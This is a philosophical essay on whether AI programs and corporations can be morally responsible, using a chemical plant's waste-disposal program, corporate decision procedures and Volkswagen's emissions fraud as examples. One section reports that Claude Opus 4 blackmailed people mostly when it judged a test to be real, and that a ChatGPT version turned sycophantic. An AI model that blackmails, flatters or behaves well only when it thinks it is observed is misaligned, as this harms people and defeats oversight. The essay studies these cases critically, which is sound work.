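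Arpaly's condition is plausible, and a functionalist can accept it. If a program ranks discharge last because it would harm the villagers, then the program avoids discharge because of the very thing that makes it wrong. Véliz also wrote that we can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only program it. That no longer describes how AI systems behave. If someone tells a language-model agent that a village drinks from the river, the agent may change its plan without any new programming. Véliz could call this a more elaborate kind of instruction. But then the difference between an instruction and a reason has to depend on whether the system feels anything, rather than on how it responds.

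### The wanton

Frankfurt described an agent with a different defect, which he called a wanton. People want some of their desires to move them and others not to, as when a smoker wants to act on his desire to quit rather than his desire to smoke. A wanton has no wants of this higher kind. In a passage that Lampert quotes, Frankfurt says that the wanton "does not care about his will". Wantons can still be rational and choose well between ways of getting what they desire. The plant's program looks like a clear case of a wanton, because it compares its options by its objective and has no attitude to the objective itself.

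Lampert argues that companies and governments must be wantons as well. On his view, a group's desires exist only as intentions that it has or hasn't adopted, so it can't reflect on one and wish that another moved it. This seems too quick, since a company could conclude that its sales targets lead it to cheat customers and resolve to stop letting those targets drive its decisions. Lampert would reply that only the company's members reflect in this way.

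A wanton can still respond to moral reasons. A man who helps anyone in distress because he cares about them, but who has never thought about his own desires, is a wanton, yet he responds to moral reasons better than most people. Lampert points out that the word "wanton" doesn't appear in Fischer and Ravizza's book. Their theory concerns how agents relate to the world, while Frankfurt's concerns how an agent's desires relate to each other. So the plant's program may be a wanton, but that isn't why it pollutes the river. Giving it a second objective for judging the first wouldn't necessarily stop it from being a wanton, because Frankfurt denied that a desire has more authority just because it is at a higher level.

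### Agents with one overriding end

Altner (2022), in *Group Agency, Constitutivism and Responsibility*, describes an agent closer to the plant's program, the one-dimensional valuer. This is a group agent with an end that makes it the kind of agent it is. It can have other values, but that end outweighs everything else in a conflict.

Suppose the plant's program ranked options by money and used damage to the river only to break ties. When the chance of a fine is 30%, discharge and storage both have an expected cost of 3 million, so the program stores the waste to spare the river. At 29%, it discharges the waste to save 100,000. This program passes the stricter test, which requires acting on a moral reason, because it does so whenever there is a tie. Coates and Swenson report a proposal by the philosopher Michael McKenna that the agent must act on a reason in more than one situation, but that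 wouldn't exclude this program, since ties can arise in many ways. The test would also have to measure how much the agent will give up for a moral reason.

Altner argues that companies that exist to maximise profit face pressure to become one-dimensional valuers. He imagines an oil company that can drill in a desert, where it would do little harm, and off the coast of Brazil, where it would endanger the environment but bear little of the cost. A company that aims to make some profit can drill only in the desert, but one that aims to maximise profit has to drill in both places or fail by its own standard. If a profit-maximising company regularly put its moral obligations first, it would stop being that kind of agent.

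He concludes that a one-dimensional valuer is at least partly amoral rather than immoral. Moral arguments can't change its decisions, so blaming it doesn't serve the usual purpose, although we can still condemn its character, regulate it and punish it. He contrasts such a valuer with a charity that embezzles money, which is immoral because nothing in its purpose required the theft.

This argument excuses profit-maximising companies too easily. A company that stopped maximising profit would still be the same company, with the same name and debts, even if it became a different kind of company. Altner replies that such a change would come from members acting outside their roles, not from the company's own reasoning. This reply is convincing only if the company has no procedure for reconsidering its aim.

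His argument works better for the plant's program, which has no such procedure and changes its objective only when an engineer rewrites it. The version that ranks by money alone does even worse than a one-dimensional valuer, because it ignores the river even when two actions are equally profitable. The version that prices the damage at 5 avoids this problem, although it still reduces everything to a single number. It gives up a saving of 1 to protect the river, so it doesn't always choose the most profitable action.

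### Questioning the goal

Hakli and Mäkelä ask whether we can imagine a robot that used to work in a factory, got bored and now does maths. They compare this robot with a soldier's son who becomes a mercenary, grows uneasy about killing, gives up almost all his values and becomes a peace activist. The second story is easy to believe about a person but hard to believe about a robot. They don't claim that robots could never change in this way, and in their main argument against robot responsibility they grant that robots can reflect on their values.

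Véliz thinks that algorithms can't respond to moral reasons and that this matters. In her example, for-profit colleges in the United States use algorithms to find people who might pay for an expensive and nearly worthless degree, by looking for people in poor areas who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. The algorithms can't ask whether this is exploitation or leave for more ethical work, and no reason could convince them to change their goal.

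The bored robot is a poor model for what is missing, because boredom isn't a moral reason. The mercenary is a better one, but it seems too demanding to require that an agent be able to change as much as he does. Many people never question the aims they grew up with, and we still blame them for being cruel in pursuit of those aims. For individual actions, it seems enough that an agent can set its goal aside when there is sufficient moral reason to. The college's algorithm would meet this condition if "contact nobody" were one of its options and harm to the people it targets could lead it to rank that option first. Véliz similarly says that a chess program that objected to its work and could act differently could at least shut itself off in protest.

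### The sentience objection

Véliz's main argument is that algorithms can't understand moral reasons because they feel nothing. An agent can treat someone's pain as a reason only if it understands what pain is, which requires having felt some. It needn't have felt every kind, since people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. But for a system that feels nothing, she writes, values are at most "items on a list", perhaps with numbers for their weight. She imagines a moral zombie, which behaves just like a person but has no experiences. If you told it that it was hurting you by standing on your foot, it might step off, but she doubts it would be responding to the reason you gave.

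She supports this with the example of psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and discuss moral arguments but feel no remorse or sympathy. The example shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee moral understanding. However, psychopaths feel pain and pleasure, so they lack concern for others, not sentience. Her argument also fits some moral reasons better than others. Knowing what pain is like is plausibly necessary for fully understanding why it is wrong to burn someone, but less plausibly so for understanding why it is wrong to break a promise. Gogoshin points out that breaking a promise is wrong whether or not anyone resents it.

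Courtenage points out that companies, like machines, have no experiences, and this point applies to Véliz too. She doesn't discuss companies, and says that until recently only human beings and natural causes such as the weather could cause harm and injustice. She could reply that a company understands pain through its members. That reply would work only if the members' understanding affected what the company did, so it wouldn't cover a company whose rules required everyone to ignore such feelings.

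Chai and Railton observe that the law regulates companies without assuming that they have a unified mind or moral emotions. Companies only need to be able to pursue goals, follow or break norms, and gain or lose from incentives. Chai and Railton think AI agents could learn norms of the same kind, such as rules against coercion and deception. This is a good reason to think regulation can work on agents that feel nothing. But a large enough fine also works on the money-only program, so the fact that regulation works on such agents doesn't show that they act for moral reasons.

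### Whether current AI responds consistently

Language-model agents are more likely than the plant's program to recognise a wide range of moral reasons, because they learn from text in which people discuss almost every kind of harm. But it is hard to tell whether they respond to the harm or to familiar signs of it.

In a paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton write that research is only beginning on how to train AI agents to respond to ethical considerations on their own. They think no fixed set of guardrails will be enough, because an action's effects and character vary with its context. They compare the training agents need to a child's upbringing. At the age of three or four, children begin to resist adults' requests that they see as harmful or unfair.

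Rewarding a system for pleasing people is a risky substitute for such an upbringing. Chai and Railton mention a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew because a change meant to make it more agreeable had made it sycophantic. A system that learns to seek approval will behave well only when doing so earns approval, much as the money-only program behaves well only when inspectors are watching.

To test whether an agent responds to moral reasons, researchers could vary the details of the plant's decision, as they could with the police form. Renaming the river or reordering the options should make no difference, but adding a village downstream should. They could then test the same harm in an unfamiliar setting, such as a Mars base where the crew shares one tank of recycled water. An agent that protects rivers but contaminates the tank has learned a rule about rivers instead of responding to the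 harm.

GPT-4o's apparent ranking of lives by country depended heavily on whether it could decline to state a preference. This gives reason to doubt that the model was responding to moral reasons, since the option to decline isn't a moral reason and shouldn't change a consistent agent's ranking.

More troublingly, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people mostly when it wrote that the situation was real. An agent that responded to harm should do the opposite, since blackmail hurts someone only if the victim exists. The pattern looks more like behaving well because someone is watching. Still, the researchers were comparing cases by what the model happened to write, so the difference might have another cause, and the model is now several generations old. In a test, nobody gets hurt and somebody is watching, and either fact could affect the model's behavior. To separate the two, researchers would have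 to vary independently whether the model believes that the victim is real and whether it believes that anyone will see what it does.

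## How companies evaluate options, and what makes the decision the company's own

The argument from ranking rests on the premise that companies consider several courses of action and rank them by outcome and risk. Business schools teach students to do this, and researchers have been asking finance chiefs about their methods for decades to learn whether companies actually do it.

### Net present value

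The standard textbook method starts from the idea that money is worth more today than the same sum next year, because its owner could invest it in the meantime. Suppose a company can spend 10 million now on equipment that will save it 3 million a year for five years. The savings add up to 15 million, but they arrive late. If the company could earn 10% a year elsewhere, a saving of 3 million one year from now is worth 3/1.10 = 2.73 million today, and the same saving five years from now is worth only 1.86 million. Adding up these present values and subtracting the cost gives the project's net present value, or NPV:

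NPV = −(cost now) + sum over years t of (cash in year t) / (1 + r)^t

Here r is the discount rate. At 10%, the five savings are worth 11.37 million, so the NPV is +1.37 million and the company should buy the equipment.

Companies can allow for risk by raising the discount rate, since investors expect a higher return from a riskier project. At 16%, the savings are worth only 9.82 million, so the NPV falls to −0.18 million and the company should not invest. The forecast is the same, so the allowance for risk alone reverses the decision.

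An expected utility calculation gives each possible mishap its own probability and cost, but a discount rate combines them all into one number. Raising the rate from 10% to 16% has the same effect as keeping it at 10% and assuming about a 5% chance each year that the savings stop for good. A company that uses 16% needn't have any particular mishap in mind.

Under the NPV rule, a company accepts every project with a positive NPV, so it only has to compare each project with doing nothing and doesn't need a ranking. Companies need a ranking when they can't do everything, for example when two projects need the same site. The order then depends on the measure. Many companies use the internal rate of return, which is the discount rate at which a project's NPV would be zero. For the equipment it is 15.2%. A repair that costs 1 million and brings in 1.3 million a year later has a return of 30%, so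 it ranks above the equipment by this measure. But at a 10% discount rate, the repair adds only 0.18 million to the company's value, while the equipment adds 1.37 million.

### What finance chiefs say they do

The best-known survey is by Graham and Harvey (2001), in *The theory and practice of corporate finance*. They received replies from 392 finance chiefs, about 9% of those they approached. A shorter account of the survey, *How Do CFOs Make Capital Budgeting and Capital Structure Decisions?*, reports that 74.9% always or almost always used NPV, 75.7% the internal rate of return, and 56.7% the payback period, which is the time a project takes to earn back its cost. The equipment's payback period is three years and four months. This measure leaves out everything that happens afterwards, so it would be the same if the equipment lasted for fifty years.

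Graham (2022), in *Presidential Address*, compared these answers with those of 461 companies, most of them American, surveyed in March 2020. The table shows the share of companies that used each method always or almost always. Large companies are those with revenue above $1 billion.

| Method | Large, 2001 | Large, 2020 | Small, 2001 | Small, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPV | 85% | 77% | 68% | 40% |
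| Internal rate of return | 85% | 75% | 69% | 40% |
| Payback period | 46% | 64% | 64% | 66% |

The two surveys reached different companies, so some of the fall among small firms may come from differences in who answered. Even so, most small firms in the later survey did not regularly use the method textbooks recommend. In their written comments, small firms mentioned shortages of money, time and financial expertise.

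The surveys give less support to the idea that companies rank their options by *risk*. Nearly 60% of the companies in the 2001 survey said they would use a single company-wide discount rate to evaluate a new project. A single rate gives a safe project and a risky one the same NPV if their forecasts are the same. About half said they always or almost always matched the rate to the project's risk, so some companies evidently do both.

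Companies also set a hurdle rate, the minimum expected return they require from a project. Among 220 companies that Graham surveyed in 2019, the average hurdle rate was 15%, although their capital cost only 9% on average. Small firms set the rate at about 16% and large ones at about 13%. The average large firm would therefore buy the equipment and the average small firm would not, even though both pay about the same for capital.

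This margin could be a sensible precaution, because finance chiefs tend to underestimate how uncertain the future is. The ranges they expected to contain the stock market's return 80% of the time did so only 26% of the time. But a general margin against surprises doesn't help a company identify which of its projects are riskier. Hurdle rates also respond slowly to events, moving by only two or three percentage points over 35 years in which market interest rates fell by about ten. One executive told Graham that the rate was "sacred" in her company because it gave mid-level staff a clear benchmark. Companies may have become more flexible since then. The Association for Financial Professionals' *AFP Survey Finds 1 in 2 Organizations Adjust Hurdle Rates* (2026) reports that half now adjust the rate in response to market volatility, geopolitics and regulation.

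A good score doesn't guarantee that a company will go ahead with a project. In a 2017 survey that Graham cites, only one company in five said it accepted every project that cleared its hurdle rate. In another, 70% of American firms said that a manager's reputation affected whether their project got money, and nearly half said that gut feeling affected investment decisions. Graham adds that companies often use NPV to justify a decision they have already made by other means, which makes them rationalisers, like the plant's fixed-rule program.

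All these figures come from what finance chiefs say, and Graham and Harvey acknowledge that they can't check whether the answers match what the companies do. Executives probably prefer to describe themselves as methodical, so the true figures for the textbook methods may well be lower.

### Good enough options and conflicting goals

Managers also seem to think about risk differently from how textbooks describe it. In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), James March and Zur Shapira drew on earlier studies, including Shapira's interviews with 50 American and Israeli executives, about 80% of whom considered only the bad outcomes when they thought about risk. March and Shapira concluded that managers pay little attention to probability estimates and a lot to whether they might miss an important target. At the chemical plant, such a manager might reject storage because a leaking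 tank would cost 21 million, whether the chance of a leak was 10% or 2%. Managers also distinguished taking risks from gambling because they expected to improve the odds through their own skill after deciding, a possibility left out of any ranking that treats the odds as given.

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people who can't work out the best option settle for one that is good enough, which he called satisficing. Suppose the plant's manager will accept any expected cost up to 3.5 million. She looks first at treatment, which costs 4 million, and rejects it. She then looks at storage, which has an expected cost of 3 million, and takes it. She never considers discharge, which would have ranked first by cost, at 2 million. Graham thinks satisficing explains much of what he found, including the simple rules and the hurdle rates that hardly change. He doesn't regard it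 as a failing, since precise optimisation may be impossible, or cost more than it is worth, in a world that is hard to predict.

A ranking also needs an objective, and a company may not have a single one. Richard Cyert and James March argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that a company is a coalition of people who want different things. The sales department wants full warehouses so that no customer has to wait, while the finance department wants empty ones because stock ties up money. The company never has to decide how much one goal is worth in terms of the other, because it can give each department its own target or satisfy one department this year and the other next year.

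Some of Graham's results are consistent with this. When he asked companies whether they would cut their dividend to pay for an attractive investment, 61% said they wouldn't, whatever the investment would earn. If they were maximising a single quantity, such as the value of the company, a high enough return would change their minds. Finance chiefs also disagree about whose interests a company should serve. On a scale from 0 (only shareholders) to 100 (only everyone else), their average answer rose from 31 in 2010 to 41 a decade later.

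Courtenage's claim that companies rank their options by outcome and risk is therefore roughly true of large firms making big investments, if "rank" includes checking a project against a threshold and "risk" includes a standard margin for error. It is less true of small firms, and false of decisions that managers make first and justify later. The plant's program ranks its options more literally than most companies do. If companies have control over their choices, ranking in the strict sense is probably not the reason. The argument can still hold, because a satisficing company also considers options, evaluates them and acts on the evaluation, but its defenders should then base it on evaluation in general and not on ranking.

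### From an analyst's opinion to a company's decision

Suppose an analyst at the plant calculates that storing the waste is the best option. So far, this is only her opinion. In an influential 1979 account, the philosopher Peter French argued that an opinion like hers becomes the company's decision through the company's internal decision structure, which consists of an organisation chart and rules for recognising when a decision counts as the company's. If the board approves her proposal by the required vote and in line with company policy, the company has decided to store the waste. It has also done so for the company's reasons, such as saving money, even if one director voted for storage because her brother sells tanks.

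French's account explains well how we recognise a company's decision, but it doesn't establish that the company controls it. If a founder owns all the shares and tells the directors how to vote, the minutes of the meeting look the same as if the directors had decided for themselves. A strict reading of the account also makes it too easy for a company to disown what its staff do. A written policy against bribery would make every bribe the employee's private act, even at a company whose sales targets nobody could meet without paying bribes.

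In *Five elements of group agency* (2023), Philip Pettit, who developed a theory of group agents with List, imagines strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together, but nothing about them as a group determines what they would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been stuck on a cliff. By contrast, a company has procedures for working out how to pursue its goals in many situations, including new ones, and it can keep those procedures when its staff change. Pettit adds that its members must knowingly go along with their parts, though they may do so unwillingly, like a worker whose only alternative is starvation.

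### A decision that most of the board opposes

List and Pettit's main reason for thinking that a company can have judgments of its own comes from the way votes combine. Suppose the plant's board agrees to treat the waste if discharging it would be harmful and treatment is affordable, and otherwise not to treat it. The three directors disagree about the facts:

| | Is discharge harmful? | Is treatment affordable? | Treat the waste? |
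|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote directly on treatment, they reject it by two to one. If they vote on the two conditions and then apply their rule, both conditions pass and the company treats the waste, although only A favours doing so. List and Pettit call this method the premise-based procedure. The board can't follow the majority on every question, because it would then hold that discharge is harmful, that treatment is affordable, and that these two facts are enough to require treatment, yet also hold that it should not treat the waste.

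With a third condition, a company can even do something that nobody on its board supports. *Do group agents have free will?* (List, 2023) gives the example of a board that will install a safety device if the danger is serious, the device works and the company can afford it. Each of the three directors rejects a different condition, so each condition passes by two votes to one. The company installs the device, although every director thinks it shouldn't.

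The company's judgment still depends on what its members think and do, since it can't change unless somebody changes their vote or the board changes its procedure. But we can't work out that judgment by counting the directors who favour treatment. So when we say that the company thinks it should treat the waste, we can't just mean that most of its directors think so.

The example doesn't show that the directors have lost control, because Director B can see where the vote is heading and block treatment by insincerely saying that discharge is harmless. Only A would then call it harmful, and the condition would fail. List notes the philosopher Lars Moen's argument that we can explain such strategic behaviour only by looking at individuals. List can accept this, because he claims only that we need to mention the company in *some* explanations. But the more freely directors can manipulate the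 procedure, the less the procedure explains the result.

### Whether companies have free will

The philosopher Kendy Hess thinks that board votes are a poor guide to how companies usually decide. *The free will of corporations (and other collectives)* (Hess 2014) emphasises decisions spread across an organisation because its members are too specialised and too busy to discuss everything together. Engineers might choose a solvent, buyers a supplier and accountants a budget, and together commit the company to a way of making paint that nobody compared with the alternatives. These commitments then lead staff to act differently from how they otherwise would, whether or not they realise it.

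Hess also describes how a company might discover that a new practice harms the environment. An employee could notice the harm and get colleagues to change what they do. Or costs could build up in several departments, each responding to its own until the practice disappears. If an employee notices the harm but does nothing, the company hasn't discovered it. Hess concludes that companies act on their own beliefs and desires and through their own reasons-responsive mechanisms, which would give them something like guidance control. She compares it to brainwashing when someone forces a belief on a company against its existing commitments. She thinks even a new chief executive could rarely do this, because changes at the top involve so much negotiation with what is already there.

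This describes a large company more realistically than the boardroom vote does, but not everything it covers is a response to reasons. If the departments stop using the solvent because it stains their overalls, the river gets cleaner only by luck. To credit the company with recognising the harm, we would need to know that it would also have reacted to a solvent that poisoned the river but didn't stain the overalls.

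List argues that companies meet all three of his requirements for free will. Companies are intentional agents, because economists can't explain what firms do without treating them as having beliefs and goals. They have alternatives, because a firm can start discussing whether to enter a new market before anything has ruled out either answer. And a company's intention makes the difference to what it does, while the attitudes of its individual members usually don't. If a board approves a plan by eight votes to one, any one director could have voted the other way without changing the result. Many other patterns of votes would also have led the company to approve the plan and act on it.

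That point about individual votes doesn't apply to the plant's three directors. Each condition passed by a single vote, so any director could have prevented treatment by changing one answer. List says that in close votes like these, the members' attitudes and the company's intention can both make a difference, and that the company has causal control as long as its intention does. This is consistent, but it means that showing the company has causal control doesn't rule out its members having it too.

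Ish Haji, another philosopher, doubts that groups can be responsible because he doubts that they are the ultimate originators of what they do. List replies that people don't control everything that led up to their actions either. A narrower worry remains, which is that the people who gave a company its aims may still work there and may change those aims whenever they like. Parents also shape a child's values, but they don't normally go on making decisions for the child as an adult.

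Hakli and Mäkelä develop a worry of this kind. They argue that the members not only control their own parts in what the company does, but also give it the purpose that becomes the core of its values and set up its decision procedure. They don't think votes like the one on treatment undermine this argument. If the company's attitudes can differ from its members' attitudes, they say, that is because the members had good reason to design it that way and did so.

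Their argument is convincing for a firm whose founder is its only director, but much weaker for a large, old company. The people who chose its purpose may be dead, thousands of shareholders may have to approve changes to its procedures, and the worker who opens the valve controls little else. No member controls the whole company just because each controls part of it. *Socializing Responsibility* (2018) describes a group whose members each respond only to a narrow slice of information. None of them understands what they are doing together, but their combined behaviour responds to reasons in the way that responsibility requires. Hakli and Mäkelä could say that the members control the company jointly. But if they can do so only through its organisation chart and voting rules, their joint control is hard to distinguish from what List calls the company's control.

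List (2019) goes too far in the other direction when he compares a company's members to parts of a body. In *Group Responsibility*, he says that the muscles and the visual cortex contribute to a person's actions without being the agents of those actions, and that a company's members likewise contribute to its actions. But a worker who is told to open the valve, unlike a muscle, can read the plan and refuse to take part. This matters a great deal to what we may blame the worker for, but less to whether the company has control. If one worker refuses and the company sends another, the first has taken no part in polluting the river, but the company still pollutes it.

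The most plausible view is that companies control their own decisions to different degrees. A company has more control when its procedures determine what it does, when those procedures would lead different people in the same posts to much the same decision, and when no single person can override the procedures at will.

### Volkswagen

In 2015 the American authorities revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and kept pollution within legal limits only during them. The head of its American business blamed a couple of software engineers. If they had acted alone and against company policy, the fraud would be theirs, not Volkswagen's, on French's account. But when the company pleaded guilty in 2017, it accepted a statement of facts that described supervisors approving the software despite colleagues' objections. The supervisors believed they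 couldn't otherwise build a diesel car that would both pass the American test and sell.

Piovarchy (2023), in *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, says that Volkswagen easily meets List and Pettit's conditions for responsibility because it faced a morally significant choice, could understand the harm and the law, and could have complied. This doesn't settle what part ranking played in making the company blameworthy.

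How much we blame a company for a choice depends less on whether it ranked its options than on what it knew about them and what it was prepared to ignore. Suppose that Volkswagen compared the expected profit from fitting better equipment, giving up on diesel cars in America, and using software to cheat on emissions tests, and found that cheating was the most profitable. Now suppose that it never made this comparison, and that its engineers and their supervisors took the first solution that worked, knowing that it was illegal and that people would breathe the fumes. Volkswagen seems just as blameworthy in the second case. But we would blame it much less if it had ranked the same options in the same order because it believed, on good evidence, that the software was legal and the fumes were harmless.

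A company can deserve blame even for failing to evaluate anything. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost 200 people died. List recounts that the official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company that ran the ferry. If the company was to blame, it was for having no adequate way of making sure that anyone thought about safety, rather than for ranking safety below profit.

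Piovarchy explains Volkswagen's guilt similarly. He defends attributionism, the view that agents are blameworthy when their actions express an objectionable judgment about what counts as a reason. Volkswagen knew, or should have known, that its cars would harm people, and it treated this as no reason to obey the law. Piovarchy thinks the company would be blameworthy even if all its members privately thought the fraud was wrong, because the judgment belongs to the company. That could be true, but the company would have a judgment of its own only if its procedures turned those members' work into a decision that none of them approved of, as happened with the safety device.

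The Volkswagen case can't settle whether attributionism or a theory that requires control is right, because the company is blameworthy on both. Piovarchy therefore compares two imaginary companies. ACME's constitution forbids it to consider the environment, so it poisons a village's water, knowing what the poison will do but unable to count this as a reason to stop. Wonka poisons a river because it doesn't know that its waste is toxic and has no reason to check. Neither company can do the right thing for the right reason, but Piovarchy thinks that only Wonka has an excuse. If ACME apologised by explaining that it couldn't consider the harm, the villagers would hardly be less angry.

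If he is right, an agent can be blameworthy for an action without the kind of control that Fischer and Ravizza require. The plant's first program still wouldn't be blameworthy, because it contains no information about harm to the river and so resembles Wonka more than ACME. The version that reports the harm accurately and then ignores it is closer to ACME, if reporting the harm counts as knowing about it.

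Whoever wrote the clause that stops ACME from considering the environment could have written a different one. A defender of the control condition can say that the villagers' anger is understandable, but that they should blame that person, because ACME only carries out a policy it never had the power to question.

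## Whether a goal set by designers removes control

Engineers wrote the plant program's objective, just as somebody wrote the clause that stops ACME from considering the environment. The program lists its options, compares them and acts on the comparison without interference, but it compares them by a standard the engineers chose. This is probably the most serious objection to the argument from ranking, because no improvement in the ranking would answer it.

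The objection builds on what the philosopher Robert Kane called covert nonconstraining control. When robbers threaten a bank employee, he knows that they are forcing him to act, and he would rather do something else. A covert controller instead gives the victim beliefs and desires that lead him to do what the controller wants. The victim then does as he pleases and feels no pressure. Kane argued that freedom depends on where a person's will comes from, as well as on what else the person could have done.

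### Limiting the options and shaping the chooser

Courtenage distinguishes an agent's capacity of choice, meaning which actions it may take, from its ability to choose, meaning how it comes to prefer one of them. A man who is secretly limited to actions that harm a particular victim has a reduced capacity of choice, but he is still responsible if he really wants to do what he does. If the person limiting him also let him harm someone else instead, he would have more options, but he was already responsible without them.

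Now suppose that X interferes with Y's mind instead, so that Y can't conceive of doing anything except harming Z. Y can physically do as much as before, but X has decided what Y will want to do. Courtenage thinks Y is no longer responsible.

A design can limit the available options and also shape how the choice among them is made. A university's charter, for example, prevents it from taking up gold mining. The designers of a program that picks candidates for promotion by their faces also supply its goal and its picture of the world, and so shape how it chooses. Courtenage thinks designers can't avoid shaping a machine's choices in this way, because they build it to achieve something and couldn't be sure it would do so if they left it free to want something else.

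At the chemical plant, leaving the recycling firm out of the option set is a limit of the first kind, and it takes away no more control than a full storage tank does. Scoring the options by money alone is the kind of influence that worries Courtenage. His argument has three premises:

1. People are not responsible for acting on values that someone else covertly implanted in them.
2. Designing a machine's values is relevantly like implanting values in a person.
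3. People design the values of machines.

Therefore, machines are not responsible for acting on those values.

Courtenage supports the second premise partly on the grounds that the victim doesn't know about the manipulation and the machine doesn't know about its design. The claim about the machine is true of the plant's program, which contains no information about its makers, but less true of language models, many of which can describe who trained them and roughly how. But ignorance doesn't seem to be the main problem. If somebody told Y what X had done, and Y still couldn't want anything except to harm Z, he would hardly be back in control. The information would help only if he could use it to change what he wants.

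Courtenage also thinks his argument defeats functionalism about responsibility, because functionalists rely on what they can observe, and they can't observe covert manipulation. That doesn't follow, because a functionalist can add a condition about an agent's past, much as a bank cares who printed a banknote as well as what it looks like. List already suggests that brainwashed people may not be responsible, but on the grounds that they lack the information to judge their choices. This may not apply to Y, who may know that his actions will hurt Z. List could cover Y under his control condition instead, since he accepts that psychological factors can remove control, but he would have to say whether having a designer is one of those factors.

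### Twins with different histories

Philosophers often argue that robots can't be responsible because they lack some capacity, such as emotion, and engineers reply that they will build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this dispute by supposing that engineers have built a robot that is conscious, has emotions, and can reflect on its values and adopt the ones with the best reasons behind them. They argue that even this robot might not be responsible, because responsibility also depends on how it came to have these capacities.

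They rely on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours every day and enjoys almost all of it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has thought about for years. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase any that compete with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann and loves it. If she reflects on her new life, she approves of it, just as Ann approves of hers. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, although their minds are now alike in every relevant respect. If he is right, the difference must lie in their histories.

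Mele explains what went wrong in terms of attitudes that an agent can't shed. An attitude is practically unsheddable if the agent's own psychology stops her from doing anything that would remove or greatly weaken it. An attitude compelled in this way isn't authentically hers unless she arranged the compulsion herself. So a smoker who pays a hypnotist to give her a permanent disgust for cigarettes would be acting on an attitude of her own.

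Unlike Beth, a robot has no earlier values for anyone to erase. Hakli and Mäkelä answer with another of Mele's examples, in which a devil creates an agent with attitudes it can't shed. The devil doesn't bypass the agent's control over its mind, because the agent never had any, but Mele still counts the attitudes as compelled. Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot that learns is in the same position. Unless engineers give it an objective, such as a reward function to maximise, it will do nothing, not even learn. That objective then guides everything the robot learns, and the robot can't shed it.

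*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2019) extends the argument to teams of people and machines. Some philosophers have suggested that a robot could be partly responsible for what such a team does. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't be partly responsible either.

The argument about learning assumes too readily that the engineers' objective is also the robot's. AlphaZero looks for moves that lead to a win, so it is natural to treat its designers' objective as its own. But in many systems, trainers use the reward only to adjust the system, and the finished system need not represent it. Similarly, a school can reward a pupil with marks for years, and the pupil can end up loving history and not caring about marks. The trained robot may still have attitudes that it can't shed, but we can't infer them from the reward function.

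Hakli and Mäkelä also say that the source of compulsion needn't be another agent, which creates a problem when the condition is applied to people. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, points out that people have no choice about wanting sugar and salt, and that they have built-in responses to newborn babies. Suppose a mother steals medicine for her baby out of love. Evolution gave her much of that love, and she didn't bring it about and couldn't shed it if she tried. Taken literally, the condition implies that her love is compelled and her responsibility for the theft is in doubt, which few people would accept.

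Hakli and Mäkelä say that determination as such is harmless and only certain kinds undermine autonomy. Gudmunsen thinks this misses the difficulty. A critic can agree that determinism is harmless and still ask for a condition on an agent's history that excludes machines but not ordinary humans.

### Plum and Ernie

Two well-known arguments turn this difficulty into an attack on compatibilism. The first comes from the philosopher Derk Pereboom, who describes four versions of a man called Plum. In each version Plum decides to kill White for selfish reasons. He deliberates, approves of his own desires and can respond to moral reasons, and no irresistible urge drives him. Only the origin of his selfishness changes:

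1. Neuroscientists manipulate his thinking directly when he is an adult.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and in his present circumstances this leads him to kill.
3. His family and community trained him so strictly in childhood that he came to reason in the same way.
4. He had an ordinary upbringing in a world where determinism is true, and ordinary causes made him selfish.

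Pereboom thinks that Plum is plainly not responsible in the first case, and that no step from one case to the next makes a relevant difference. For example, it can't matter whether the programming took place a few seconds or forty years before the murder. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either, and that if determinism is true, we are all in Plum's position.

Mele's zygote argument uses only one unusual case. Diana, who knows the complete state of a deterministic universe and its laws, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She assembles a zygote, atom by atom, in a woman called Mary. As Diana has worked out, the zygote grows into Ernie, an exceptionally self-controlled man. Thirty years later, he thinks the matter over, judges that a certain action is best, and performs it, which brings about the event. In a more extreme version, Diana plans everything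 Ernie will ever do. If Ernie isn't responsible, and if his zygote differs in no important way from any other in a deterministic universe, then nobody in such a universe is responsible.

Most machines resemble the second Plum, or Ernie, more than Beth, since their makers were at work before there was any agent to interfere with. This makes the case against machines seem stronger, but it also threatens to excuse people. Anyone who excuses the plant's program because engineers gave it its values has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't excuse a polluter whose genes and upbringing gave him his. Sceptics about free will needn't explain this, because they excuse the polluter too. A compatibilist can either say that the designed agent is responsible after all or find something that distinguishes design from ordinary causes. The philosopher Michael McKenna calls these the hard-line and soft-line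 replies.

### Accepting that the designed agent is responsible

Harry Frankfurt thought that people who identify with the desires that move them are responsible for what they do, however they came to have those desires. He saw no paradox in the idea that a manipulator might create a morally free agent. Gary Watson agrees. He finds it hard to see why control by another person should threaten freedom if control by the natural world doesn't. He judges either kind of control by whether it leaves the agent with the features that responsibility requires.

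On this view the first premise is false and Beth is responsible for what she does, which McKenna finds jarring. It is less jarring if we separate what the dean did to Beth from what she does afterwards. The dean wronged her terribly, and we can easily confuse sympathy for a victim with a judgment that she has lost control. Suppose that the new Beth steals a graduate student's results so that she can publish more. She knows that this is wrong and could resist the temptation, and the student would have good reason to be angry with her. Yet most people would probably blame Ann more for the same theft, at least in the first few weeks after Beth's change, because the old Beth would never have done it, and the hard line doesn't fully explain that reaction away.

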